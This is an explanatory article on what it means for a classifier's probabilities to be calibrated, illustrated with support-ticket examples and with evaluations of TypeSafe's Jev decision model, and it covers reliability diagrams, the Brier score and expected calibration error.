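# Calibrated probabilities from small classifiers: what they are calibrated against and how to check

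## Classifiers that report probabilities, and the claims made for them

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. Many classifiers also give each category a number. A company might run one on its customer support messages and get billing 0.82, technical 0.13, sales 0.05 for "My card was charged twice this month". Makers of these systems often call the numbers calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given 80% are right about 80% of the time.

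The simplest program takes the top category and sends the message to the billing team. A more careful one sets a decision threshold, the probability required before the program acts alone. This message goes straight to billing if the threshold is 0.8 but waits for a person if it is 0.9. Programs can also add up probabilities to estimate how many messages concern billing. For three messages with billing probabilities of 0.82, 0.40 and 0.10, the estimate is 1.32. Adding up the probabilities for a month of messages forecasts the billing team's workload without anyone having to read them.

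Picking the top category only requires the probabilities to be in the right order, but thresholds and sums depend on their actual values, which can be far off. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers on one family of classifiers, describes a study of crash reports in which the probabilities implied that 4.8% of cases had the features in question. Human judges put the figure at 2.7%, so summing the probabilities would have overcounted these cases by more than three quarters.

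Thresholds matter most when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose neglecting an urgent ticket is ten times as bad as rushing an ordinary one. If p is the probability that a ticket is urgent, rushing it has the lower expected loss when 10p exceeds 1 − p, which happens once p passes 1/11, or about 0.09. A ticket at 0.15 should therefore go to the front of the queue even though "not urgent" is the top answer. That reasoning fails if the 0.15 is wrong. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for such classifiers, compared acting on the probabilities with acting on the top answer for ticket priorities. When under-prioritising was the worse error, acting on the probabilities increased the loss for the two most accurate models and reduced it for the weaker ones. A model can therefore be the best at choosing answers and still give misleading probabilities. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What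 Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* points out that even good calibration supports estimates of average loss or reward but does not make a model useful for deciding each single case.

### From scores to probabilities

Classifiers usually start by computing a raw score for each category, which can be any number, positive or negative. The source of the score is easy to see in an old-fashioned spam filter. As *Language Models for Text Classification* (Raschka, 2026) describes, the filter counts how often each word occurs in the email, ignoring word order, and training finds a weight for each word, so that some words push the score towards spam and others away from it. A modern neural network does a much longer calculation, but it also produces one score per category.

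A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. If the support message scores 2.80 for billing, 0.96 for technical and 0 for sales, the exponentials are about 16.4, 2.6 and 1. They add up to about 20.1, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05.

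Doubling all three scores keeps their order but changes the softmax results to roughly 0.97, 0.02 and less than 0.01. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show which set of probabilities is more accurate. The results always sum to one, even when none of the options fits, so a job application sent to the same classifier would still get three probabilities adding to one. For this reason, Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from an independent benchmark site, advises users to add an "other" option.

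Practitioners often call a model's output a score, and call it a probability only after calibration. Google's People and AI Research group (PAIR) gives the example of a classifier that assigns each day a number between 0 and 1 for rain. Most applications only check whether the score passes a threshold, which gives a yes or no. Calibration is an extra step that converts the score into a probability.

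### Classifiers for one task, and decision models

A classifier is traditionally trained for a single job. The company collects past messages and records the right category for each. These categories are the labels, and the messages with their labels are the training data. AI Engineer, in a primer on machine learning, defines a label as the recorded answer that the model is trained to predict. Whoever recorded the labels may have made mistakes. The company holds back some labelled messages and doesn't use them to train the model or adjust its probabilities. This held-out data shows how well the model does on new cases.

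Training of this kind also teaches the model each category's base rate, which is the share of cases in a population that belong to that category. If 60 of every 100 messages in the training data concern billing, the model will tend to give a vague message a high billing probability, which is appropriate as long as future messages come in the same mix.

With a decision model, the user writes the question and the list of options at the time of the call, and the model returns a probability for each option and no text. To change the categories, the user edits the request, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels and retraining. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, points out that fine-tuning requires data many users do not have, in response to the common remark that such a product is "just a fine-tuned BERT" (BERT is an older language model that developers often adapt to classification).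 Raschka notes, however, that on a narrow, well-defined problem a special-purpose classifier will probably do as well, as fast and as cheaply.

Large language models (LLMs) can score options nobody trained them on because they already give a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Tahir (2026), in *Build your own decision model*, lists the options as A to E, blocks every other token and takes the letter with the highest probability. The model answers in one pass, meaning one run of the calculation from input to output, whereas writing out a structured answer token by token took eleven passes in Tahir's example. But Tahir warns that, without additional training, the number attached to the letter probably reflects how likely that token is to come next rather than how likely the answer is to be correct.

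### Jev

Decision models became widely known in September 2026, when TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, released Jev. The company's founder, Diogo Almeida, had worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT. Jev entered early access on 15 September, the same day the company announced $40 million in seed funding led by the investment firm DCVC. Constantin (2026), in *TypeSafe Jev*, reports that within 24 hours Jev had reached 13% of the paying teams on Vercel, a cloud platform where developers can call many companies' models. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One model", after Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking.

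A request to Jev contains a "state" (the text or data to judge) and any number of questions about it. The *Introduction* page of TypeSafe's documentation lists three types of question. Jevals recorded or displayed the examples below.

| Type | What the user asks | What Jev returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Pick one of up to 255 options | The pick, a probability for each option, a confidence value | Which team should handle a failed payout? Billing, 0.97 |
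| Score | Place the state on an ordered scale | The average level, a probability for each level, a confidence value | How positive is a review? Mixed (level 1) 0.69, Positive (level 2) 0.31, average 1.31 |
| Noul (short for Bernoulli) | Is this statement true? | One probability of yes | Is this email phishing? 0.96 |

The price is $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output, and TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. One request logged by Jevals, with four questions about a coding agent's proposed command, cost about two thousandths of a cent. At that price, a program can request a judgment at almost every step, and people will not look at most of the answers.

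Copes (2026), in *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, shows the code that follows such a call. If the probability that an email is a sponsorship inquiry exceeds 0.9 and the product is a developer tool, the program sends a rate card. Otherwise, it queues the email for a manual reply. In the Jevals example of the failed payout, a customer has to pay two contractors by Friday. Jev returned a probability of 0.89 that the customer needs a reply today. The sample code beside the example replies first only above 0.9, so this customer would have waited.

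In the launch post *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) argues that a model that gets a task right 95% of the time cannot automate it unless it also signals which answers fall in the other 5%. Jev is supposed to supply that signal. The post's central sentence is "All answers are accompanied with calibrated probabilities and confidence scores."

The sentence does not make clear whether "calibrated" covers both the probabilities and the separate confidence value that Jev returns for Choice and Score. These can differ, as in Copes's illustrative response, which has 0.97 for the chosen option and 0.95 for confidence. Elsewhere in the post, Almeida explains the word as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker property than calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time when it gives 90%, and 50% of the time when it gives 70%, fits that description but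 is badly calibrated. A person could still use its numbers to review the most doubtful tickets first, but a program that took the 90% literally would make four times as many mistakes as that figure implies.

### What is public about the training

TypeSafe attributes the calibration to a training method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to a reward for its outputs. For chat models, the reward comes largely from human preferences or from answers that a program can check. Almeida says RLCD instead optimises for "epistemically honest probabilities". Constantin reports that TypeSafe trains Jev entirely on synthetic data that it generates itself. Tang and Zheng note that the architecture, the training data and the reward are not public. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026)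 reports that TypeSafe released neither the model's weights (its learned numbers) nor a model card, the usual summary of a model's training and test results.

Laya, an open counterpart that a single developer in India published on 18 September, takes the same three types of question and gives some idea of what such a reward can look like. Maier (2026) describes how it works in *Laya, Jev and the Return of the Discriminative Model*. Laya inserts a marker into the input for each option, computes a score at each marker, and applies a softmax over the options of that question alone. Training adds random noise to the scores and moves the model towards the variations that receive more than the average reward of their group. The reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, which is highest on average when the model outputs the true probability.

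The logarithmic rule, one of the scoring rules that Laya uses, scores a prediction by the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose that 70% of messages of a certain kind concern billing. A model that gives billing a probability of 0.70 for these messages scores on average 0.7 × ln 0.70 + 0.3 × ln 0.30, or about −0.61. A model that gives 0.95 averages about −0.93, because it scores very low on the 30% that don't concern billing. The average score is highest at 0.70, but that 70% is the frequency among the training messages, as labeled. It is unknown whether TypeSafe's reward works the same way.

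Laya is also small in the ordinary sense. Its English version has 421 million weights, about a quarter as many as the 1.7-billion-weight language model in Tahir's demonstration, and it answers one question in about 40 milliseconds on a single modest graphics processor. Jev, which runs on TypeSafe's servers, took a median of 264 to 276 milliseconds in an independent test that Maier cites, including the time to send the request across the Atlantic. TypeSafe describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM". Laya and Jev both answer in a single pass and choose from a short, closed list of possible answers.

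### What TypeSafe has measured

TypeSafe's own tests measure things other than calibration. Its comparison of four business workflows reports accuracy, cost and response time. Jev gave the reference answer, taken from two other models, 67.8% of the time, level with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at roughly a three-hundredth of the cost. About a third of Jev's answers were counted wrong, so users need to know which answers to doubt, but the comparison doesn't report calibration. TypeSafe's *Jev*, the October announcement of Jev 1.14, contains charts of an internal measure of intelligence, but it advises readers "Don't believe it entirely" and recommends that they favour their own tests. TypeSafe closely guards the validation set behind the charts. The text of the announcement gives no calibration error and no table comparing stated probabilities with results.

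Outsiders began evaluating Jev within days. Of the 28 papers that Tang and Zheng found from 19 to 24 September, 22 evaluated Jev itself. Of the 17 papers that used a decision model's probabilities as calibrated, or described them as calibrated, 13 checked whether they were. *Jev-IDS* (2026), which applies Jev to detecting intrusions in computer networks, notes that a typed probability, one attached to an option from a fixed list, is not automatically calibrated. Other companies also claim that their products give calibrated probabilities, including the classification service Nyckel in its *Confidence Scores*.

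Molas thinks the claim cannot hold in general, however good the training. Two companies may define spam identically but receive very different mail. If both send Jev the same email with the same question, they get the same probability, because users cannot retrain Jev and every account runs the same weights. Jev has no access to either company's base rate of spam unless someone includes it in the request, so a probability that matches the frequencies in one inbox may not match them in the other. Labels can also differ. If one support desk files a failed payout under billing and another files it under technical, a probability of 0.97 for billing is right at the first desk and wrong at the second. Testing whether the probabilities from Jev or any other classifier are calibrated therefore requires first deciding which cases to test on and whose labels to treat as correct.

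## What it means for probabilities to be calibrated

Suppose a company has settled both matters. Its population is the support tickets that arrived last year, and the correct answers are the ones its staff recorded. To see whether a classifier's probabilities of "urgent" are calibrated, the company collects all the tickets that got 0.7 and counts how many of them the staff marked urgent. The share should be 70%, and the match should hold just as well at 0.2, at 0.9 and at every other value the classifier gives. As a formula:

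P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

Y is the label of a case, 1 for urgent and 0 for not urgent. The score is the probability the classifier returns, between 0 and 1, and the vertical bar means "among the cases where". p stands for any value the classifier returns in this population, so a model that returns only 0.2 and 0.9 has to meet the condition only at those two values.

The P on the left is the frequency of urgent tickets among all tickets in the population that have score p. This is why Molas treats calibration as a property of the data as well as of the model.

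Tickets with the same score can also differ in how likely they are to be urgent. Suppose half of the tickets scored 0.7 are outage reports, 90% of which are urgent, and half are refund requests, 50% of which are urgent. Overall, 70% are urgent, so the score is calibrated, even though it is too low for outage reports and too high for refund requests.

### Three versions for longer lists of options

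With three or more categories, people use the word "calibrated" for at least three different properties.

*Top-answer calibration* means that, among cases where the highest probability is p, the option with that probability is correct in a share p. *Per-category calibration* applies the two-category definition to each category as a yes-or-no question ("is it billing?"). *Whole-list calibration* means that, among cases with the same complete list of probabilities, each category's share of the cases equals its listed probability. A model with whole-list calibration also has the other two.

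Top-answer calibration can hold while per-category calibration fails. Here are 200 support messages from a classifier that only ever returns two lists:

| Messages | Probabilities (billing / technical / sales) | Labels recorded (billing / technical / sales) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| 100 | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.10 | 40 / 50 / 10 |

The top answer always has probability 0.60. It is correct for 70 messages in the first row and 50 in the second, or 60% of the 200 messages. But messages with a billing probability of 0.60 concern billing 70% of the time, and messages with a technical probability of 0.60 concern technical problems only 50% of the time. Pooling the billing and technical answers cancels the two errors. Adding up the billing probabilities to forecast workload would give 90 billing messages, but 110 would arrive.

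Per-category calibration can hold while every list is wrong:

| Messages | Probabilities (billing / technical / sales) | Labels recorded (billing / technical / sales) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| 100 | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| 100 | 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 50 / 40 / 10 |

Of the 200 messages with a billing probability of 0.60, 120 concern billing. Of the 200 with a technical probability of 0.30, 60 are technical, and the other probabilities also match the observed frequencies. Yet none of the three lists matches its row. In the middle row, technical and sales have equal probabilities, but sales messages are 1.5 times as common as technical ones. This mismatch matters to a company that weighs the cost of a lost sales lead against the cost of a delayed repair.

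The kind of calibration a program needs depends on how it uses the probabilities. A program that messages the top team whenever the top probability passes 0.8 needs top-answer calibration, and one that sets a separate threshold for each team needs per-category calibration. Whole-list calibration is needed when the program compares how serious several possible mistakes would be. It is the hardest to check, because few lists of probabilities recur. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a benchmark of 11,257 questions for this kind of model, multiple-choice questions have a median of five options and a maximum of 255.

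According to ICLR Blogposts, most deep learning research on calibration considers only the probability a model gives its top answer. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, define perfect calibration for the whole list of probabilities. Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, offer a statistical test for models with several categories. They argue that existing methods mostly compare models with each other instead of assessing a single model. TypeSafe's phrase "calibrated probabilities" doesn't specify which definition Jev's Choice answers are supposed to meet.

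### Four levels of strictness

Medical statisticians use related terms for models that predict a patient's risk of disease. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) distinguish four levels of calibration for yes-or-no outcomes, each stricter than the one before.

A model has *mean calibration* if its average predicted risk equals the share of patients who have the disease. This is enough for forecasting workload, because the predicted risks then add up to the number of cases.

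*Weak calibration* adds a condition on how spread out the predictions are. The statistician converts each prediction p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits a straight line:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

The intercept a should be 0 and the slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0, a prediction of 0.90 corresponds to a real frequency of about 0.85. Building a model on too few patients can produce such a slope even when the form of the model is correct. In a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, a model built on 100 patients had a slope of 0.80 on new cases, and its average predicted risk was 55% when 49% had the event. With 10,000 patients, the slope was 1.00.

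*Moderate calibration*, the definition at the start of this section, requires predictions to match observed frequencies at every score. It can fail where weak calibration holds, because weak calibration checks only the intercept and slope of a straight line, which can miss a curved relationship. In another simulation, the true risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, and the model used the raw value. On the 10,000 patients used to build the model, the intercept and slope were perfect, as standard fitting guarantees, but a flexible curve showed that predictions departed from the observed frequencies.

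*Strong calibration* requires the right frequency for every combination of inputs, so it would rule out the score that lumps outage reports with refund requests. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian. Their simulated patients had four characteristics with three values each, which makes 81 combinations. With 10,000 patients to build the model and 10,000 to test it, the frequencies for single combinations did not match the predictions. They came close only with ten million patients for each step. For a classifier that reads text, a combination of inputs is an exact message, and most messages occur only once, so there is no observed frequency to compare with the prediction.

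In *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it*, Richardson and Pospisil write that only the true model is calibrated on every possible slice of the data. They suggest the approach they use at Google, which is to calibrate overall and then on a few slices that affect important decisions. For the support desk, refund requests might be one of those slices.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend moderate calibration as the goal because it is enough to guarantee that acting on the probabilities does no worse than treating every case alike. The same reasoning applies to the urgent tickets. Let t be the share of urgent tickets at which rushing a group and leaving it are equally good. If the score is calibrated, a share p of the tickets with score p are urgent, so it is better to rush groups with scores above t and leave those with scores below t. A program that follows this rule therefore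 does at least as well, on average over the population, as one that rushes all the tickets or none. Mean and weak calibration don't guarantee this.

### Calibrated but useless

A calibrated model may do no better than always predicting the base rate. If staff marked 200 of 1,000 tickets urgent, a model that returns 0.2 for every ticket is calibrated, because 20% of the tickets given that value are urgent. But it can't rank any ticket above another. Richardson and Pospisil give the same example with a spam filter that assigns 0.1 to every email because 10% of email is spam. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), a paper on weather forecasting, notes that calibrated forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to carry any information.

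A second model, the sorting model, gives 0.8 to 200 of the tickets, 160 of which are urgent, and 0.05 to the other 800, 40 of which are urgent. Like the constant model, it is calibrated. A third, the inflated model, separates the tickets into the same two groups but returns 0.95 and 0.15, so it isn't calibrated.

Accuracy hardly distinguishes calibrated from uncalibrated models here. If the program treats a ticket as urgent above 0.5, the sorting model and the inflated model each classify 920 of the 1,000 tickets correctly. The constant model classifies 800 correctly but finds none of the urgent ones.

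The difference matters when the program acts on the values. If neglecting an urgent ticket is again ten times as bad as rushing an ordinary one, the program rushes every ticket above about 0.09. With a loss of 1 for each ordinary ticket rushed and 10 for each urgent ticket neglected, the sorting model leads to 40 errors of each kind, for a total loss of 440. With the inflated model, the program rushes all 1,000 tickets, for a loss of 800, the same as with the constant model. Someone who knew that the inflated model's 0.15 really meant 0.05 could raise the threshold and reduce the loss to 440, but finding that out requires labelled cases.

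### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950, measures the whole quality of a set of probabilities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, coded 0 or 1:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The constant model's prediction differs from the outcome by 0.8 for each of the 200 urgent tickets and by 0.2 for each of the other 800, so its score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. The sorting model scores 0.07.

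In 1973 Murphy showed that the score splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, group the cases by the probability they got. Let pₖ be the probability of group k, fₖ the share of its cases that turn out positive, wₖ the group's share of all cases, and b the base rate. Then:

reliability = Σₖ wₖ (fₖ − pₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ wₖ (fₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

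Despite its name, the reliability term measures calibration error, so zero is best. Resolution measures how far the groups differ from the average case, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by comparing scores. The inflated model has a Brier score of 0.0825. Replacing its 0.95 and 0.15 with the observed frequencies, 0.8 and 0.05, lowers the score to 0.07, and this drop of 0.0125 is the reliability term. Always predicting the base rate scores 0.16, which is the uncertainty term. The resolution term is the difference between 0.16 and 0.07, which is 0.09.

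| Model | Probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Sorting | 0.8 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Inflated | 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.0125 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.0825 |

The inflated model therefore has a far better Brier score than the constant model, even though only the constant model is calibrated. *General Decision Models* reports a similar result for real decision models. SII-Decision-4B had a calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) of 0.084, against 0.015 for Intern-Decision-4B, but it had the better Brier score, 0.383 against 0.399. These Brier scores add up the squared differences over all the options, so they run higher than the yes-or-no scores above. Both models answered the same questions, so the most likely explanation is that SII-Decision-4B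 separates easy cases from hard ones better. It was also slightly more accurate, at 71.9% against 70.7%.

Brier scores from different populations aren't comparable, because uncertainty depends on the base rate. If only 1% of tickets are urgent, a model that always returns 0.01 has a Brier score of about 0.01. That looks much better than the sorting model's 0.07, but the model can't help choose tickets because it gives every ticket the same probability.

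Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the error of a perfectly calibrated score into two parts. Their example has two equally common kinds of case, one positive 90% of the time and the other 10%. A model that always returns 0.5 is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from ignoring the difference between the two kinds and 0.09 is uncertainty that the input can't resolve. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards can remove only the reliability term, which is already zero for this model. Removing the 0.16 requires a score that distinguishes the two kinds.

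### Why proper scores reward honest probabilities

Suppose 70% of the tickets in some group are urgent and a model has to return one probability p for all of them. Writing q for the true share, the expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p. The first term is zero only when p equals q, so the model gets its best score by returning 0.7. This makes the Brier score strictly proper, like the logarithmic rule in Laya's training. A rule is only *proper* if no answer can score better than the true probability but another can score equally well.

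Some rules that look just as reasonable lack this property. One is the absolute difference between p and the outcome. For the same group, returning 0.7 gives an average difference of 0.42 and returning 1 gives 0.30, so a model scores better under this rule by being overconfident. Under the Brier score, returning 1 is worse, with a score of 0.30 compared with 0.21 for returning 0.7. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 when the top answer is right.

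Training with a proper score does not by itself make a model calibrated. Fine-tuning a language model normally minimises the logarithmic loss, which is proper, yet Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, found that it greatly improved the models' decisions while leaving their probabilities worse than they could be. They blame overfitting, meaning the models had adapted too closely to the small training set. A proper score rewards honest probabilities on the examples used to compute it, but a model can score well on a small set by memorising it. Proper scores also reward resolution, so a change in training can improve the score while making calibration worse.

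### Ranking, and "higher confidence means higher accuracy"

Almeida's explanation of "calibrated", that higher confidence means higher accuracy, describes ranking and is a weaker condition than calibration. The inflated model meets this condition because tickets it scores at 0.95 are urgent more often than tickets it scores at 0.15, although neither score matches the fraction of those tickets that are urgent.

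The AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking. For the tickets, it is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent ticket has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. The constant model's AUC is 0.5, the same as chance. The sorting model and the inflated model both have an AUC of 0.875, because they put the tickets in the same order and the AUC depends only on order. Richardson and Pospisil saw this with a Google model that predicts whether a user will opt out of notifications. They adjusted its probabilities with two different order-preserving functions, and the AUCs matched to eight decimal places, although only one of the functions produced calibrated probabilities.

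Even when a classifier ranks its answers well, a user who takes its probabilities literally can pick a bad cut-off. ICLR Blogposts describes an image classifier that gives a probability of 0.9 to half its answers, of which 80% are right, and 0.7 to the other half, of which 20% are right. The probabilities average 0.8, so a user who wants 80% accuracy would accept every answer and get 50%. Accepting only the answers at 0.9 would give 80%, but the user couldn't tell that from the probabilities alone.

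In one early test, Jev's confidence scores fit TypeSafe's description but did not meet the definition of calibration. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev sort messages from a public dataset into 77 categories. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, and answers between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time. The higher-confidence group was right more often, but anyone who accepted the lower group's answers based on their scores would expect 30 to 40 mistakes per hundred and get 56.

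## Measuring calibration on held-out data

Measuring calibration takes held-out data, because a model can look much better on its training cases than on new ones. Outsiders can't always tell whether a model was trained on a public test set. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy et al., 2026) reports results from 346,009 requests to Jev, drawn from 37 public datasets. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Jev got 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions right and 91.3% of the others, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses and two open models did clearly worse on the calculation questions. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev was trained on MMLU questions. A company that labels its own recent messages largely avoids this doubt.

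### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Suppose the company has labelled 1,000 messages. It runs the classifier on each one and records the top-answer probability and whether the top answer matches the label. It then groups the messages by score and compares each group's score with the share of right answers. To keep the arithmetic short, this classifier returns only three scores:

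| Score | Messages | Right | Share right | 95% interval for the share | Share right minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 460 | 0.92 | 0.89 to 0.94 | −0.03 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 | −0.10 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 124 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.68 | +0.02 |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Here the point for 0.80 lies well below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident there. The point for 0.95 lies slightly below it, and the point for 0.60 slightly above. Many diagrams also have a histogram of the scores at the bottom, since a large gap between a point and the diagonal matters less if few cases have scores near that point.

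Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |fₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in group k, N is the total number of cases, pₖ is the group's mean score and fₖ is the share of the group's cases that the classifier got right. For the values in the table, the result is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.049.

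A simpler check compares the overall averages. The mean score is 0.835 and the classifier is right 79.4% of the time, a gap of 0.041. This is smaller than the ECE because the classifier was right slightly more than 60% of the time on messages it scored 0.60, and averaging over all messages lets that surplus offset part of the shortfall in the other two groups. ECE ignores the direction of each group's gap, so the gaps can't offset each other. It is never smaller than the overall gap, and the two are equal only when no two groups err in opposite directions.

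When Deußer and colleagues asked Jev many yes-or-no questions about each text, most of them about rare labels, Jev's mean probability of yes was 0.209, but the true share of yes answers was 0.041. The difference, 0.168, equals the ECE they report, so Jev overstated the probability of yes across practically the whole range.

An ECE measures calibration only for the probabilities used to compute it. Deußer and colleagues used the top option's probability for Choice questions and the probability of yes for Noul questions. Their Choice figures therefore don't show whether the probabilities of the other options are calibrated.

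### How bins and small samples distort ECE

Most models return many different scores, so testers sort them into bins such as 0.80 to 0.90. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020), the most common choice is 15 bins of equal width. Deußer and colleagues also used it.

With few cases per bin, measured ECE tends to be too high, even for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, suppose such a model gives 1,000 cases scores near 0.8, and the cases are split into 20 bins of 50. Each bin should contain about 40 right answers, but by chance one might contain 36 and another 43. The standard deviation of the share of right answers in a bin is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.057, and the average absolute gap is about four fifths of that. The measured ECE is therefore about 0.045, although the true value is zero. Quadrupling the cases in each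 bin to 200 halves this error to about 0.023.

A tester can find this noise level for any dataset by keeping the scores, randomly marking each answer right or wrong according to its stated probability, computing the ECE, and repeating the simulation many times. For the 1,000 messages in the table, a calibrated model would average about 0.015, so most of the measured 0.049 is real miscalibration. The noise is larger in small datasets. Deußer and colleagues report an ECE of 0.236 for Jev on 116 prompts, some of which tried to hijack a model's instructions. With so few cases, a calibrated model would get about 0.11 if its scores were spread evenly over the 15 bins, and less if they clustered near 0 and 1.

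Fewer, wider bins reduce the noise but let opposite errors cancel. If a classifier is right on 72% of 100 messages scored 0.82 and 98% of 100 messages scored 0.88, each group is off by 0.10. A single bin from 0.80 to 0.90 has a mean score of 0.85 and 85% accuracy, so the measured gap is zero. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the best number of bins grows only with the cube root of the number of test cases. The estimate's error shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes about eight times as many labels.

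Pooling datasets can hide errors in the same way. Tang and Zheng describe a study of Jev as a detector of misbehaving AI systems, in which the ECE was 0.047 across all benchmarks pooled, but the median ECE on individual benchmarks was 0.168. Larger datasets also have more weight in the pooled result. Deußer and colleagues found an ECE of 0.028 over 279,925 Choice answers, but three of the 22 datasets supplied 63% of those answers. The unweighted mean ECE across datasets was 0.061, and the highest was 0.279.

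Bin edges also affect the reliability diagram. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three diagrams look very different, and the one with 10 bins has a sharp spike near 0.25 that comes from a sparsely filled bin.

Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid nearly empty bins, and Roelofs and colleagues found that they give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. They suit Jev less well because its probabilities come in steps of 0.01, from 0.01 to 1.00, according to Tang and Zheng. An accurate model often repeats the same high values, and tied scores can't be split between bins. The steps do let a tester with enough data group answers by their exact value instead of using bins. But 5,000 answers spread over 100 values leave only 50 per value on average,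 which brings the noise back to about 0.045 for scores near 0.8.

### Correcting the estimate

Squaring the gaps makes the noise easier to remove, because the squared gap in a bin exceeds the true squared gap on average by the variance of the observed share, which the tester can estimate and subtract. For the table, the weighted average of the squared gaps, which is the reliability term of the Brier score, is 0.0035. The correction lowers it to 0.0030 and its square root from 0.059 to 0.055. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses this type of correction and derives an interval for the result. Roelofs and colleagues found that a corrected estimator worked best for well calibrated models.

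For miscalibrated models, one study recommends its own estimator, which adds bins as long as the share of right answers keeps rising from each bin to the next. The choice of estimator affected which recalibration method looked best. When the study compared three recalibration methods on each of ten image classifiers, the usual ECE led to the same choice as a more careful reference estimate for three classifiers, and the study's estimator did so for seven.

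*V-ECE* (2026) splits the labelled cases in two, using one part to fit a function that estimates the real frequency at each score and the other to measure the calibration error. For the ordinary ECE, the function only has to identify correctly whether the real frequency is above or below the score. Where it gets this wrong, the error in the ECE estimate is proportional to the miscalibration at that score, so mistakes have little effect where scores are nearly right.

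### Diagrams without bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues determine the groups from the data. Their method sorts the cases by score and starts with each case as its own group. It then merges neighboring groups whenever the higher-scoring one has a lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall as the score rises. For example, suppose five tickets have scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the second, fourth and fifth were urgent. The frequencies start as 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second is higher than the third, so those two tickets merge and get 0.5 each, which leaves 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

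Two testers with the same data now get the same diagram. The method assumes that a higher score never means a lower real frequency, which is reasonable for most classifiers. Dimitriadis and colleagues add a band around the diagonal that shows how far a perfectly calibrated model's curve would stray by chance. They also report how much the Brier score improves when the fitted frequencies replace the scores. That improvement is never negative, so even a calibrated model will appear slightly miscalibrated in a small sample.

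*Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* recommends sorting the cases by score and plotting a running total of the differences between outcome and score. For the table, the total reaches +4 after the messages at 0.60, which had 124 right answers where the scores implied 120. It falls to −26 after the messages at 0.80 and to −41 after those at 0.95. The line is steep where the scores are badly off, and the plot doesn't depend on a choice of bins.

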